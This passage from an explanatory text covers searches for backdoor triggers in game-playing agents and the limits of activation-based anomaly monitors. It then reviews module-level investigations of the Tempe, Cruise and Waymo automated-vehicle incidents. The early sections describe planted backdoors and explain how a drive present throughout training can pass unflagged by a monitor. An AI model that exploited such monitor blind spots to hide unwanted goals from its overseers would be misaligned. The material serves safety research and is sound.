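4. If the agent falls over or does unusually badly although nobody is opposing it, treat the opponent's movements as a likely trigger.

A single search often failed. In the hardest case, it found a trigger from only 11.6% of the random starting conditions, so the researchers ran many searches in parallel. For each game and body type, they tested 50 agents with backdoors and 50 without, and they report that the parallel searches classified every agent correctly. The movements the searches found often differed from the planted ones but had the same effect. Retraining the agents on these examples made them win more often against the trigger.

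This is strong evidence for the kind of backdoor they tested, which makes an agent fail quickly. The search would miss a backdoor that redirected the agent without lowering its reward. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it. Finding a harmful sequence does not prove that anyone planted it. A similar search produced the program that learned to beat KataGo by exploiting a weakness that had arisen in ordinary training.

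### Normal behaviour for an abnormal reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the search for behaviour that looks normal but has an unusual cause. Suppose the grid agent normally goes to the coin because one circuit detects the coin and passes on its position. In a new grid, the agent again walks to the coin, but because a different circuit has responded to a pattern in the walls and happens to steer it in the same direction. The action is correct and every activation may be within its usual range, but different activations caused the action.

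A monitor for such cases would need a record of both the agent's common states and how it normally produces its behaviour. In the maze-solving network, for example, researchers could check whether the mouse still heads for the cheese when the channels that track the cheese are inactive. They would also have to allow for the network's other ways of tracking it.

The robot failure detectors do not cover cases where the internal state is abnormal but the behaviour looks normal. Those trained on labelled runs count any completed task as a success, even if the robot completed it for the wrong reason. Vyas and colleagues' experiment comes closer because the trigger is hard to spot in the picture, but their agent walks into lava, so its behaviour is abnormal as well as its activations. A harder test would use a trigger that changes how the agent chooses its route but not the route itself.

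### Why an unwanted drive can look normal

An alarm shows that the agent's internal state differs from the record, but not what the agent is pursuing. In the example with two units, the state with x at 2 and y at −2 has the same score as the one with x at −2 and y at 2, though the two could have different causes. Engineers can look up which activations contributed most to the score, but they then have to use the same probes and interventions as before to find out what those activations do.

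A drive that was present throughout training is even harder to detect, because the monitor's record of normal activations includes it. Suppose one unit pushes the grid agent towards the top-right corner, and its activation during training averaged 5, with a standard deviation of 1. In operation, an activation of 5 adds nothing to the anomaly score if the other units are also at their averages. An activation of 0 would be five standard deviations below the unit's average, so the monitor would raise an alarm if the drive disappeared.

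Moving the coin might trigger an alarm because the agent has never seen such an image. But the monitor could raise the same alarm for an agent that seeks coins, since that agent would never have seen one either. If engineers then decided that moved coins were harmless and added those episodes to the record, the alarm would stop for both agents, even though one of them would still walk to an empty corner.

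Detectors trained on failures can do better, but only after people have labelled the behaviour that the agent's drive produces as failure. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent ran skilfully to the end of the level without collecting the coin. Someone who judged success by reaching the end would have labelled those runs as successes, and a detector trained on those labels would have learned not to flag them.

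A monitor could detect a drive that became much stronger than it was in training. An activation of 9 in the corner unit, for example, would be four standard deviations above its average. To detect the drive at its ordinary strength, engineers need a comparison from outside the agent's own history, such as a second agent trained with the coin in varied places. They would still have to match up the two networks' activations before they could tell which differences concern the coin.

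## Accident investigations that traced faults between modules

After an accident, investigators can compare a machine's internal records with where the people and vehicles really were. The most detailed public examples come from automated vehicles. These vehicles have a planner, and their designers divided the driving between modules that pass results to one another.

### What each module passes on

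The usual chain has five stages:

1. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian".
2. Tracking links the detections of an object over time, which gives its past positions and its velocity.
3. Prediction estimates where each object will go next.
4. Planning chooses a path and speed for the car.
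5. Control turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

The car can log the result of every stage, so an investigator can read how the car classified an object at a given moment, which path it predicted for the object, and what the car planned and did. Researchers need probes to recover similar information from a game-playing network, and they may misread it.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

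| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
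| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer round; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle's goal, for example, was to follow its lane. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the object's past positions. An object newly classed as "other" therefore had neither usable past positions nor a goal, so the system predicted it would stay where it was.

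Suppose someone walks at 1.5 metres per second towards a lane 4.5 metres away. Two positions measured half a second apart are enough to predict that the person will enter the lane in about three seconds. If the class changes between the two measurements, the system has only one position and cannot detect that the person is moving.

The perception module never classified the woman as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for jaywalking. If it had done so consistently, the prediction module could have extrapolated her path from her velocity, even away from a crosswalk. Instead, the planner treated her as a stationary object and prepared to pass on the right, the side she was walking towards.

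Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the system held back its braking during the delay while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator when the delay began. If braking as hard as its limits allowed could still prevent the collision after the delay, the system would do so. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

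A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the late prediction mattered more than the delay. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second, about 22 metres from the point of impact. The system limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. If it had started braking at once, the car would still have hit the pedestrian, at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. But 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42.

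The limits also mattered. The local police found that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it could have stopped in about 21 metres, even from the point where the delay began.

Volvo had also fitted its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread signals, and because the brake module had no way to decide between commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

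Each part of Uber's system followed its own rule, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so checking individual modules for faults would have found none. The repeated changes in the object's classification might have triggered a runtime alarm, but only if such changes were rare in normal driving.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and named Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It considered limitations to be expected in experimental software and thought Uber should have guarded against them. Uber later changed the software so that objects kept their tracking history when their class changed. It also allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of unavoidable collisions, and left Volvo's system on.

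### San Francisco, 2023

Unlike the car in Tempe, which misinterpreted the scene before the collision, a driverless taxi in San Francisco interpreted the scene correctly at first but then misinterpreted the collision. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her in front of the taxi, which was run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. Fortune (2024) reported that the taxi ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet.

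Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided. After hitting her, the taxi classified the contact as a side impact, so it pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business, in *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, attributes this decision to three errors: the taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the taxi had hit her, and got its own position wrong.

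Pulling over is reasonable after a minor side collision because it clears the lane, but the planner was responding to a wrong description of the event. The taxi had tracked a pedestrian nearby moments earlier, so a rule that kept it still until it found her again would probably have prevented the dragging.

Cruise recalled the software that November. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) quotes the company's explanation that its "Collision Detection Subsystem" could make a car pull over when it should stay still. Another robotaxi company, Zoox, later issued a recall over a similar danger. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a stopped Zoox vehicle could lose track of a person lying beside it and drive on. If a collision had put the person there, a system separate from tracking would detect the impact and notify remote staff.

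### A rule that overrode stopping for a school bus

The best-documented recent case involves two rules in Waymo's driverless cars. One kept a car stationary while a school bus had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The other required the car not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars sometimes stopped for a bus, determined that they were in its way, and drove past it while its signals were still on.

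The rule about blocking already existed, but the behaviour appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Suppose, for example, that the planner moves the car whenever the estimated chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle exceeds 0.5. If the old prediction method gives 0.3 for a stopped bus and the new one gives 0.6, the car now drives off even though the planner is unchanged. The new method could even be more accurate on average, so engineers who tested prediction separately might see only an improvement.

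This was a conflict between submodules in vehicles on public roads. People at Waymo had designed both rules and could state which one took priority, whereas in the chess network Leela, training produced the opposing tendencies and researchers had to infer them from interventions. Waymo's engineers found the problem while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing buses. By mid-November they had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that avoiding a blockage no longer took priority over staying stopped. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions.

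The same behaviour later occurred for a different reason. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The car had stopped correctly before the worker's error, but from outside the incident looks like a failure of the software fix.

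In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents in the regulator's earlier evaluation happened after Waymo finished the update. The review will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The count alone does not show that the two rules still conflict, because the later incidents may have had another cause.

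Other recalls involved faults at different points in the chain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* attributes one Zoox case to an "inaccurately confident prediction" of another vehicle's behaviour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a Waymo car that detected flood water it might not be able to cross, then slowed down and drove in. Perception had worked, so the fault lay somewhere between recognising the danger and deciding to stop. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from roads and weather where this might happen again.

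### Evidence from the manufacturer

These explanations depend heavily on the companies involved. Uber supplied the Tempe dataset and played back the sensor data for the investigators. The NTSB could check the car's movements against Volvo's separate recorders, but those did not record how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian.

The published review of the Cruise crash consists of a 109-page legal report and an 86-page technical analysis with parts removed (Koopman, 2024). The law firm behind the review had both Cruise and General Motors as clients (Smith, 2024). In the Waymo recalls for school buses and flooding, the cause field is blank, so readers have to infer the cause from the description of the defect. A third Waymo recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), says that cars entered freeway construction zones because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other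 hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The description does not establish which module was responsible, because the first would be a planning fault and the second a perception fault.

Claims about what would have prevented a crash rest on replay or simulation. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). Engineers who know how an accident happened can easily write software that handles it. The claim would be more convincing if the same version had also processed thousands of recordings of ordinary driving without braking unnecessarily.

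Few detailed investigations exist, and most began because someone was hurt or a car broke the law. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The software may often have discarded a pedestrian's history without causing harm, and the one-second delay may have prevented some dangerous false stops. A timeline of one crash cannot show how often either happened.

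### When one network replaces the chain

Some developers want a single end-to-end network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Such a network might have avoided the Tempe failure, because it would have no handover at which a rule could discard a pedestrian's history. But nobody could have compiled the Tempe table from its logs, which would contain sensor data, commands and perhaps many unlabelled activations. Engineers also could not repair the network by changing the priority of one named rule. They would have to retrain it and check what else had changed.

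Interpretability research offers a partial substitute. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) studied three transformers that forecast how road users will move. These networks act as a prediction module and don't drive a car, but their activations are just as unlabelled. Probes could read a road user's speed, acceleration, direction and type from the activations. In one network trained on Waymo's driving data, the probe for speed was right 94.5% of the time. This is weak evidence about what the network learned, because speed is one of its inputs.

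They then steered the forecasts by adding a multiple of the main direction in which the activations for slow and fast road users differed. The forecast speeds rose and fell almost in proportion to the multiple. In one example, raising the speed also changed the predicted route so that it still fitted the lanes. Computing the direction from a sparse autoencoder's features made the response slightly more regular, increasing R² from 0.969 to 0.984.

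To test whether steering the model could correct its forecasts, the researchers altered recordings so that road users moved at about half their original speed. Steering by the corresponding amount reduced the average position error by 64%. But the researchers knew the size of the change in advance, and no car acted on the forecasts.

The directions in this study are too similar for an accident investigator to use the same method to check whether a network misjudged an object's type. The investigator would take a recorded approach, add a "pedestrian" direction to the object's activations, and see whether the forecast path then crossed the car's lane. If the directions were distinct enough, a crossing would be evidence that the network had misjudged the type. But the slow-to-fast and pedestrian-to-vehicle directions are only 10.9 degrees apart, and the sparse autoencoder reduced the angle to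 7.8 degrees. An edit meant to change the object's type would also change its apparent speed, so the investigator could not tell which of the two the network had got wrong.
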